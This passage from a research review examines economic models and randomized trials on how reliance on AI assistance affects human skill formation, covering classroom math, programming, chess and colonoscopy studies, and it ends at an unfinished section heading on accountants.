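The planner more than halves AI use when all entrants are beginners, but a group of low-skill workers still depends on AI completely. The planner can correct one cause of the trap, which is that workers ignore their effect on the record, but not the other, which is that learning is slow. For the least skilled, the losses from the years of poor work needed to become experts would exceed the gains over the rest of their careers. The planner therefore leaves them dependent on AI and restricts it mainly for people in early and middle career, who have more to gain from practice.

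In a comparison of long-run states, the planner improves welfare by 5.9% with a range of entrants and by 12.3% with only beginners. These gains fall to 1.5% and 0.3% when the comparison includes the years in which people do worse work while they rebuild their skills. The percentages refer to the model's own measure of well-being and don't translate directly into wages or national income.

The word "trap" can also mislead, because a new worker in Cai's model is better off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI, by 7.0% on average with a range of entrants and 13.8% with beginners only. Because she chooses for herself, she avoids the augmentation trap, as in Caosun and Aral's model. But she and everyone else miss out on the better AI they could have had if more people had kept contributing their own judgment.

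#### How far the calibration can be trusted

Cai's figures have a firmer basis than those in the other models in this section, but only some come from data. Cai fits the speed of learning without AI to how American wages grow with experience, but chooses the price of AI rather than estimating it. That price is low enough to attract unskilled workers but not everyone, which helps to produce two groups. Cai also sets the quality of the record before AI so that the AI's data are as informative as the best human expert, which is too modest for tasks on which AI already outperforms the experts.

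The most important number is how much people learn when AI does the work, as a share of what they learn by doing it themselves. Cai uses 25%, based on three randomised experiments in which people with AI learned about 49%, 83% and 84% as much as people without it. Cai compounds these results into yearly figures, so 83% over one month becomes 0.83^12, or about 11%, over a year.

This step is hard to justify, because someone who learns at 83% of the normal speed all year has learned 83% as much by the end, not 11%. Cai reports that the two peaks have already faded at 75%, so two of the three experiments, taken at face value, would not produce them. The 49% comes from people who delegated fully, which is closer to what the number represents, and Cai also cites the Polish colonoscopists as evidence for a low figure. The two-peaked distribution is therefore plausible for people who delegate fully,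 but the calibration doesn't establish it.

Cai finds that better technology alone doesn't solve the problem. With beginners only, making the AI twenty times as efficient at using the record leaves the record's quality at 18.1, because almost nobody is adding anything new. The planner's advantage grows from 12.3% to 36.6%. These results assume that AI needs human judgment to improve. Cai accepts that AI can learn by itself where results are quick and easy to check, as in formal mathematics. He expects the model to apply best to work such as legal analysis, where it can take years to find out whether a judgment was right.

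Cai cites a 25% drop in weekly contributions to Stack Overflow after the release of ChatGPT. But fewer posts don't necessarily mean less new information, since many of the questions people stopped posting may already have been answered.

### When firms automate the tasks that train juniors

In Cai's model, workers can always choose to practise, but a junior lawyer can't practise reviewing contracts if her firm has given them all to an AI. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, call such tasks the curriculum through which people become senior, and model what happens when a technology can do them.

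In the model, junior workers gain skill at a rate proportional to the range of tasks that firms still give to people. Once they are skilled enough, they become managers, who create new tasks. When technology gets cheaper, firms automate more of the existing tasks, which slows juniors' learning. But managers can also use the technology to create new tasks, some of which juniors will learn from.

An economy with little scope for learning on the job has only one long-run outcome. When there is a lot of scope, the long-run outcomes with automation come in pairs, one with fast learning and one with slow learning or none, and wages sustain each one.

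When juniors learn quickly, they have a reason to stay in junior jobs longer, so firms must pay managers more to draw juniors into management. This leaves less to pay juniors, so firms keep giving them tasks and they keep learning quickly. When juniors learn slowly, their wages are higher relative to managers' wages, so firms automate more of their work and learning stays slow.

Afrouzi and colleagues' simplified model has two possible outcomes under settings that allow full automation. Juniors either learn nothing, which Afrouzi and colleagues call the human-capital trap, or learn at 83% of the fastest rate the model allows. If the technology becomes cheaper, the first figure stays at zero and the second rises to 92%. These figures are new calculations with invented settings. The model doesn't determine which outcome an economy will reach, because that depends on what everyone expects everyone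 else to do.

Firms would have little reason to leave the trap, since their profits are about the same in both outcomes. In the trap, they gain more from automation but have fewer kinds of work to sell, and these effects roughly cancel out. Workers bear the loss over their whole careers. Early pay is also a poor warning sign, because where firms still employ juniors in both outcomes, they pay them more in the one with slower learning.

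A junior might offer to work for less in return for training. Afrouzi and colleagues discuss models by Garicano and Rayo and by Ide in which this can work if she and one employer can make a deal. In Ide's model, a wage floor can prevent her from offering a large enough pay cut. In Afrouzi and colleagues' own model, a firm employs so many juniors that one person's lower wage wouldn't change what it automates. The firm also won't choose to preserve the tasks that train juniors, because the skills are useful throughout the industry and, as Becker argued about general skills, workers can take them to other employers.

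Like Huang and Vishnoi's model, this model leaves out people who check and correct AI drafts, so it overstates the danger if juniors learn a lot that way. Cai cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell by 7.7% at firms that adopted AI while senior employment didn't change. That is consistent with these careers becoming harder to enter, but hiring figures don't measure how much the remaining juniors are learning.

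### Different failures call for different remedies

In all four models, people may rely on AI more than is good for everyone, but what goes wrong is different in each. The remedies in the table follow from what people ignore in each model.

| Model | What people ignore | Remedy | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | Mainly their own future skill | Training, and tools that make users put in some effort | Theory, not fitted to data |
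| Acemoglu and colleagues | What others could learn from their effort | Better sharing of human knowledge, a limit on the accuracy of AI advice | Thresholds derived from theory, key values unknown |
| Cai | The quality of the data AI learns from | A charge on AI use or required hands-on work, strictest for novices | Partly calibrated, with the price of AI chosen |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | Juniors' chances to learn across the industry | A tax on profits from automation and a subsidy for creating new tasks | Numerical examples |

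Some of these remedies would conflict. Limiting the accuracy of AI advice might protect shared knowledge, but slowing the technology in general would also make it harder for managers to create new tasks for juniors. Afrouzi and colleagues warn against a blanket tax for this reason. Pooling information better always helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but in Cai's model, making better use of the record achieves little unless people are also encouraged to add to it.

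Warning people about skill loss could help those who have overlooked their own future. It would do much less about the other three failures, because a worker or firm that fully understood them would still bear only a tiny part of the harm. These failures also differ from the conflict between an impatient manager and an employee who wants to keep her skills, which the two could in principle settle with a contract that protects her practice time. No contract between them would pay her for what strangers learn from her work.

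## Randomised trials that take the assistance away

All the models above predict what people will be able to do alone after using AI for a long time. Researchers can test such predictions by taking the AI away from people who have used it and comparing their work with that of people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference the skilling effect. A negative effect means that the AI users either lost skill (deskilling) or gained less than they would have without AI, as in never-skilling.

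### The comparisons a trial needs

Imagine doctors who have spent six months reading scans, some with an AI system and some without. The results below are invented.

| Past six months | Today's scans | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 80% |
| Without AI | With AI for the first time | 88% |
| With AI | With AI | 86% |
| With AI | Without AI | 74% |

The immediate effect is what the AI adds the first time a doctor uses it, here 88 − 80, or 8 points. The habituation effect is how assisted work changes as doctors get used to the AI, here 86 − 88, or −2 points. The two add up to the total benefit of 6 points that a hospital would find by comparing its AI users with doctors who never had AI. The skilling effect is 74 − 80, or −6 points, and the hospital would miss it because it isn't part of that total.

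Researchers also cannot infer the skilling effect from habituation. Doctors might get better at working with the AI by learning when to overrule it, yet lose the ability to read a scan without it.

A trial that measures all these effects needs one group for each row of the table. Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering the dates on which some doctors gain the AI and others lose it, and derive how many doctors to put in each group. For 200 doctors and two periods, their formula gives 62 who never have the AI, 51 who always have it, 51 who gain it and 36 who lose it (calculated for this report). The never-assisted group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. The group that loses the AI is the smallest because only the skilling effect depends on it, so a trial mainly about deskilling would need to make it bigger.

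Most trials use simpler designs. If researchers give some doctors AI throughout and others none, they can measure the total benefit but not the skilling effect. If they decide at random for each case whether to show the AI's advice, every doctor soon has some experience with AI, so the unaided cases no longer show how doctors would perform if they had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this second design gives a biased estimate of the total benefit if results steadily rise or fall with the amount of earlier help.

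### How lost skill can inflate productivity estimates

Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 argument that skill loss biases estimates of AI's effect on productivity. The table shows one way this can happen. Suppose the hospital switches the AI off on random days and compares its AI users' work on the two kinds of day. It would find a benefit of 86 − 74, or 12 points, which is twice the true figure. In general, such a comparison gives

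measured benefit = total benefit − skilling effect

Subtracting a negative skilling effect makes the AI look more useful than it is, as in Heydari's example. If the doctors had learned from the AI instead, the same comparison would understate its benefit.

Random assignment doesn't remove this bias if everyone in the trial was already using AI, and people who have never used AI for their work are getting harder to find.

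In the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people's speed with the assistant overstated their later speed alone by 0.22 items a minute, while among those who had not asked for help, earlier speed understated later speed by 0.15. AI companies' usage records can mislead in the same way on a much larger scale. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these records cover people's tasks, conversations and outputs, but do not show whether people are becoming more capable of working alone.

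### Lower scores after AI supplied the answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI help in mathematics with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third group had a guided tutor, a version of GPT-4 whose instructions contained the correct solutions and common mistakes and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

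Students with only books scored 28% in practice and 32% in the exam. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 14 percentage points but lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, or 17% of the books-only average. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 36 points but had almost no effect on exam scores. Students with the chatbot still didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought it had improved their exam scores.

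The chatbot's mistakes might have caused the lower exam scores, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, checked this by comparing problems on which the chatbot erred often with those on which it erred rarely. The estimates imply an exam loss of about 3.5 points for problems the chatbot always got right, so its errors would account for only about a third of the total loss (a new calculation). But the 3.5-point figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students used the chatbot as a crutch, and the most common message students sent was a request for the answer. If so, today's far more accurate models would still do most of the same harm.

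Experienced adults can also learn less when AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. (The paper reports the gap as 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The lower scores reflect less learning of the new library rather than a loss of existing skill. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the pattern was the same at every level of experience.

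Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested skills that most adults already have. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half the participants could use an AI assistant that already had the answer to each problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

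| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers. So the AI group kept more of its weakest members. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they excluded people based on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

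People can score lower because they are less able to solve problems or less willing to try. If people would have solved the problems they skipped as often as those they attempted, the extra skipping accounts for roughly 40% of the gap in each experiment (a new calculation). Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. However, participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and there was no penalty for giving up. Participants are also unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions within 15 minutes. Nobody tested them again later, so the effect could have worn off the same day.

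### When people choose how much help to take

People who ask AI for answers tend to do worst afterwards. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants' screens and sorted those who used AI into six groups by how they used it.

| Style of use | People | Quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
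| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged 69%. These scores and the overall gap between the groups suggest an average of about 66% without AI. These averages are new calculations. So people who used the AI to understand the library learned about as much as those without AI, while people who let it do the thinking learned about half as much. However, the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the AI.

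The second fractions experiment shows why that choice matters. People who said they had mainly used the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people who had the AI and said they didn't use it solved 89%, 12 points more than those who never had it. The AI can't have improved the skills of people who didn't use it, so they were probably better at fractions to begin with. The three easy problems at the start of the experiment were too crude a test to show this difference. If more able people ask for less help, the answer-seekers' low scores also partly reflect lower initial ability. The same goes for the logic puzzles, where people who had asked for AI later solved 3.42 items a minute and the others solved 3.86.

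Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly deciding who is allowed to ask for help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a randomised trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, in which more than 200 members of chess clubs trained on an app for twelve weeks. The app alerted every player when a position contained a very good move, without showing the move, and gave an explanation after they had played. Half of the players also had a button that revealed the best move. Those with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players weeks later.

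Players used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they were pressing it every three or four moves. Strong players overused it too. People who played chess for its own sake were somewhat more restrained, but not enough to avoid the problem. According to Poulidis's project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the harm was concentrated in positions the player would find difficult but within reach. Players with the button also completed fewer training games, so they may have learned less partly because they practised less.

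This is strong evidence that easy access to answers slows learning, but it doesn't measure the skilling effect, because both groups had AI help. Even the players with the button might have improved more than they would have without the app. An app that warns players about important moments without giving the answer may well be better than no AI.

### When an example teaches more than practice

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Coach not crutch* that AI help can improve people's later unaided work. They gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied those principles instantly, some rewrote it alone, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

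People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, and their lead was just as large a day later. They had also put in less effort, making about a quarter as many keystrokes. When Lira and colleagues asked 150 other people to predict the result, nearly two thirds expected practice without AI to work better.

GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, which could have favoured people who imitated the tool's style. But human readers agreed with the result. They were asked which of two letters was more likely to win an interview, and they chose letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, against 50% for those who had practised alone and 47% for those who hadn't practised.

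The people who practised alone did no better the next day than those who had not practised at all. So using the AI replaced an exercise that taught them almost nothing with a good example. In a later experiment, people who only looked at an AI-written letter improved as much as those who practised with the tool. In another, with 2,997 people, practising with AI helped more than comments from professional editors.

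Cover letters may be especially suited to learning by example, because a reader can quickly see much of what makes one clear, such as short paragraphs and a list of qualifications. A finished program doesn't show how its author found the errors in earlier versions, so examples probably work less well for debugging, though these experiments can't settle that.

### Opposite results from ordinary chatbots

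Two trials let university students use an ordinary chatbot to learn about a new topic, with opposite results. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and the rest had to use sources such as textbooks and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right, and the other group got 68.5%.

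Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes in a computer lab to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. In an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Only about 68% of those allowed to use AI did so, so the immediate gain for actual users may have been nearer 10 points. That figure is this report's calculation, and it assumes that being allowed to use AI had no effect on students who didn't use it.

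How the students used the time they saved could explain the difference. In the lab, AI access didn't change how long students worked, but those who had it spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. Barcaui's students could stop whenever they liked, and those with ChatGPT studied for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the others.

Barcaui argues that study time can't fully explain the gap between the groups, because 0.65 points out of 10 remain after adjusting for it, compared with 1.1 before. This adjustment isn't convincing, because the adjusted averages imply that an hour of study adds 0.27 points in one group and 0.08 in the other, when the method should assume the same effect in both. There was also no test straight after the talks, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place, forgotten more quickly, or both.

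Nobody checked whether Barcaui's comparison group avoided AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. If some of the Brazilian students did the same, the true gap would probably be larger. Contractor and Reyes had staff watching the students, but each of their tests had only five questions.

### Whether the results depend on what the AI replaced

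Most of these results fit the idea that AI lowers later performance when it does the work that would have taught the skill, and does little harm when it does other work. The table puts the main results on a common scale. The figures for the school trial are new calculations from its published scores.

| Trial | People | What the AI mainly took over | Time until unaided test | Effect in standard deviations |
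|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Writing and fixing code, for many users | Minutes | −0.74 |
| Barcaui | 85 | Much of the study time | 45 days | −0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | Answering the questions | Minutes | −0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions repeated | 585 | Solving the problems | Minutes | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | Solving the problems | Same session | −0.19 |
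| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | Little, since it gave hints | Same session | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Some of the writing | Minutes | +0.27 |
| Lira and colleagues | 2,238 | Practice that taught little | One day | +0.41 |

Among the trials that found harm, the larger ones found smaller effects. The tasks differ, so this could be a coincidence. But small trials can only detect large effects, and researchers may be more likely to publish a small trial when it finds one. So the loss from a short session with a chatbot that supplies answers is probably closer to 0.2 standard deviations than 0.7.

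Other simple explanations fit the results less well. Lower effort can't fully explain them, because people who practised cover letters with AI tried less and learned more. Saved time can't either, because the programmers who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors learned the least and were also the slowest. Mistakes by the AI can't explain the fractions results, because that assistant had the correct answers.

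The guided tutor's results don't fit the proposed explanation well. The tutor left the work to the students and more than doubled their practice scores, yet they did no better in the exam. Perhaps the hints explained some things but spared students other useful work, and these effects cancelled out. Bastani and colleagues' results can't show whether that happened.

The essays in Contractor and Reyes' trial are the other awkward case. Students with AI spent less time writing, but their later unaided essays were better in style and more relevant to the question. They might have learned from the AI's prose, as people did from the cover letters. But the later gains were larger among students who asked the AI to explain concepts than among those who had it write for them, which suggests that understanding the topic mattered more than seeing good examples.

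Researchers also risk choosing an explanation to suit the result, such as deciding after a trial finds harm that the AI must have replaced something important. That explanation is most convincing where researchers randomly varied the kind of help, as in the school and the chess clubs. Fan proposes going further by randomly varying whether AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation, and linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their skills. Researchers could then predict which kind of help would do harm before seeing the scores.

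### Few experts, short exposure and no test of recovery

Nearly all these trials study people who are learning something new, so they are better evidence of never-skilling than of deskilling. In the chess clubs, both groups improved, but one improved less. The closest thing to a decline is in the second fractions experiment, where people who used AI for answers scored 11 percentage points lower at the end than at the start, while the scores of those without AI hardly changed. But this drop occurred within 15 minutes and partly reflects their willingness to try.

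None of the trials takes AI away from experienced professionals after months of routine use, which is the situation most models of deskilling describe. Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of working days in a year would be a mistake, because people might learn to use the tool better, or the small losses might add up. The chess trial lasted long enough for habits to change, and reliance on AI increased, but the trial had no group without AI to show the total effect on skill.

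The trials also provide little evidence about whether people recover. Barcaui's test after 45 days and the later chess tests suggest that a gap can last, but nobody gave the AI users extra unaided practice to see how quickly they caught up. The loss matters much less if they would catch up in an afternoon than if they would need a year. Wang and Baiocchi's design could provide evidence about recovery, because doctors who lose the AI continue without it until the trial ends.

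Evidence for two stable outcomes is weaker still. The growing use of the chess button fits the idea that reliance leads to more reliance, but it would also fit a simple habit that eventually levels off. Huang and Vishnoi's proposed test for a tipping line would be more convincing if researchers also randomised each person's starting reliance. If people were splitting into experts and dependents, their unaided scores should spread out. Bastani and colleagues found no significant change in the spread of exam scores, although four sessions may be too few for a split to appear. Barcaui describes the ChatGPT group's scores as more spread out, but their standard deviation was smaller, at 1.5 points compared with 1.7.

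These tests measure only what people can do alone, so, like the one-skill models, they can miss an improvement in how well people supervise an AI.

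## Evidence from professionals who use AI at work

A study at four colonoscopy clinics in Poland incidentally came close to testing how well experienced professionals perform alone after using AI routinely. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Researchers treat it as a measure of skill because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

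### A fall in unaided detection at four Polish clinics

Late in 2021, the clinics installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a randomised trial, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the system was installed. It excludes the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

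The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If nothing else changed that winter, this fall is an estimate of the effect of AI use on their unaided skill. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they had expected a small effect at most. They saw the drop at several clinics and in most of the doctors, and took it as a sign that behaviour had really changed.

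The drop varied widely between clinics. The last two columns below for clinics 2 and 4, and the later rates for clinics 1 and 3, were calculated for this report from the published totals.

| Clinic | Detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

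Clinics 1 and 3 account for about four fifths of the missing detections. Without clinic 3, the fall in the detection rate shrinks to 4.5 percentage points, and its confidence interval just includes zero. The fall was also uneven among the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

The top clinics may have fallen furthest because they had more to lose. Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain the larger falls at the top clinics, but it explains the average fall across all four less well, since lucky and unlucky spells should roughly cancel out.

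### What else changed that winter

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more. Based on the effect of age in a Norwegian study described below, the age difference would lower detection by about 2 percentage points, while the larger share of men would raise it by about 1 (both are new estimates). Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the result barely changed. But they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients, so they couldn't fully adjust for how likely those patients were to have adenomas.

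The increased workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The clinics did 795 eligible examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and 1,382 in the three months after. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors with fuller schedules may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the study has no record of how long they took. Budzyń and colleagues point out that experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. This is a good argument against a slow trend, but it doesn't rule out an effect from a sudden change in their working day.

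Results from the days with AI add to the doubt, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on those days, below their old unaided rate of 28.4%. In a randomised trial elsewhere, the same system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. So something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. It could have been deskilling, if the doctors searched less carefully all the time and the AI only partly made up for it, but hurried examinations or healthier patients would have had the same effect.

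A hospital that compared only days with AI to days without it would have credited the AI with a benefit of 2.9 points, although detection had fallen since the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain part of the benefit reported in other colonoscopy trials, where doctors working without AI on a given day had also often used it on other days. The same bias affects productivity estimates.

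Outside experts have mostly urged caution. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, changes in patients and the season as possible explanations. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Observing even a few clinics without AI over the same months would have helped to separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter.

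### Lost skill or less careful searching

If the AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did 648 unaided examinations in the later period. Adding a proportionate share of the skipped ones brings this to about 840 (a new estimate), so they probably did at least as many as before. Caosun and Aral's law could still predict a loss, because it depends on the share of work handed over, which was about half. But a fall of a fifth in three months would require a learning rate of about 2 a year, roughly seven times the value in the analyst's table. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot so much so quickly.

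A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the colonoscopy image when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected a computer to help. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe this as looking for the AI's marks instead of polyps. A doctor with this habit still knows what an adenoma looks like, so she might return to her old standard much sooner than someone who had to relearn to recognize one.

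In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) see the change as "skill reallocation". They think doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may turn their attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

If doctors had put their attention to better use, they might have found more of the dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06, and the doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight after. The doctors may have missed mostly minor growths, but these counts are too small to rule out a serious loss or a useful gain in detecting dangerous ones. The detection rate also excludes sessile serrated lesions, a different kind of precancerous growth that takes more effort to see. Budzyń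 and his co-authors agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that any deskilling could be worse for detecting these lesions.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics, first without AI, then with it, and then with it completely removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study counts examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

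| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Unaided after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant change in unaided detection. For the experienced doctors, the estimates are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. An effect as strong as the Polish one would be a fall of about 7 points (these conversions are new calculations). The Norwegian results therefore make a large and lasting loss unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

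Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would point to a lapse in attention more than lost knowledge. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and some of the doctors found its sound disturbing, so they may never have relied on it much. And if the Polish doctors mainly missed very small adenomas, the Norwegian measure wouldn't have detected the same problem.

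A steady score is less reassuring for the less experienced doctors. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no improvement in what these doctors could do alone over about 17 months, the time between the average examination in the first phase and the average one in the last. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so it can't rule out that AI kept these doctors from improving (never-skilling). Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

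A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors kept alternating between AI and unaided work. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed 53 doctors (the number is from the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) at a hospital in Yokohama from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that alternating with AI always makes unaided work worse. But the doctors had three years to improve for other reasons, and they too might have improved more if they had never used AI.

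The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points to a different problem in the Japanese data. In the rooms without AI, doctors found larger adenomas more often and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors by drawing their eyes to trivial growths. If so, AI would make the assisted work worse, regardless of its effect on the doctors' skills. However, the researchers matched similar patients instead of assigning them to rooms at random. The difference in cancers seems large for distraction alone, so the patients may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

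*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That is fair, but the results point more towards a temporary lapse in attention, or no effect, than towards a rapid loss of expertise. None of the studies covers doctors who have used AI for nearly all their examinations over many years.

### Cancer specialists who felt their intuition rusting

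Unlike colonoscopy, radiation treatment planning has no simple score that can reveal a decline in skill, because several different plans may suit the same patient. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year studying a five-site North American hospital system where AI had begun to draft these plans for clinicians to review and adjust. They worked with 42 people, including doctors, physicists and hospital administrators, through interviews, workshops and sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked.

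With the AI, planning was 15% faster, the plans scored better on a standard measure of radiation dose, and people felt more confident. After a few months, however, some of them began to worry. One experienced specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another complaint was about accepting the AI's suggestions without knowing the reason for them.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' manual skills atrophied, but what the clinicians said in interviews is better evidence that they were checking less. A specialist who approves a plan too quickly may still be able to draw up an excellent one herself, and interviews can't measure how good it would be. Some of the time saved, which the hospital counted as a gain, might even have come from skipped checks.

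Many participants saw AI as meant to replace them, which may have made them quicker to notice a loss of skill or more willing to report one. During the year, clinicians asked for help deciding when to trust the system, so the researchers added a panel showing which colleagues had made earlier decisions on a case and why. The study therefore describes AI use combined with an attempt to reduce over-reliance.

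A hospital could test the claim without waiting for a breakdown by asking specialists to plan a few cases from scratch, mixing those plans with ones they made before they started using the AI, and having colleagues grade them all without knowing which were which. Without such a test, "intuition rust" is a useful early warning that people are thinking less about each case, but it is unclear whether their ability has also declined.

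### Accountants who could no longer do the work

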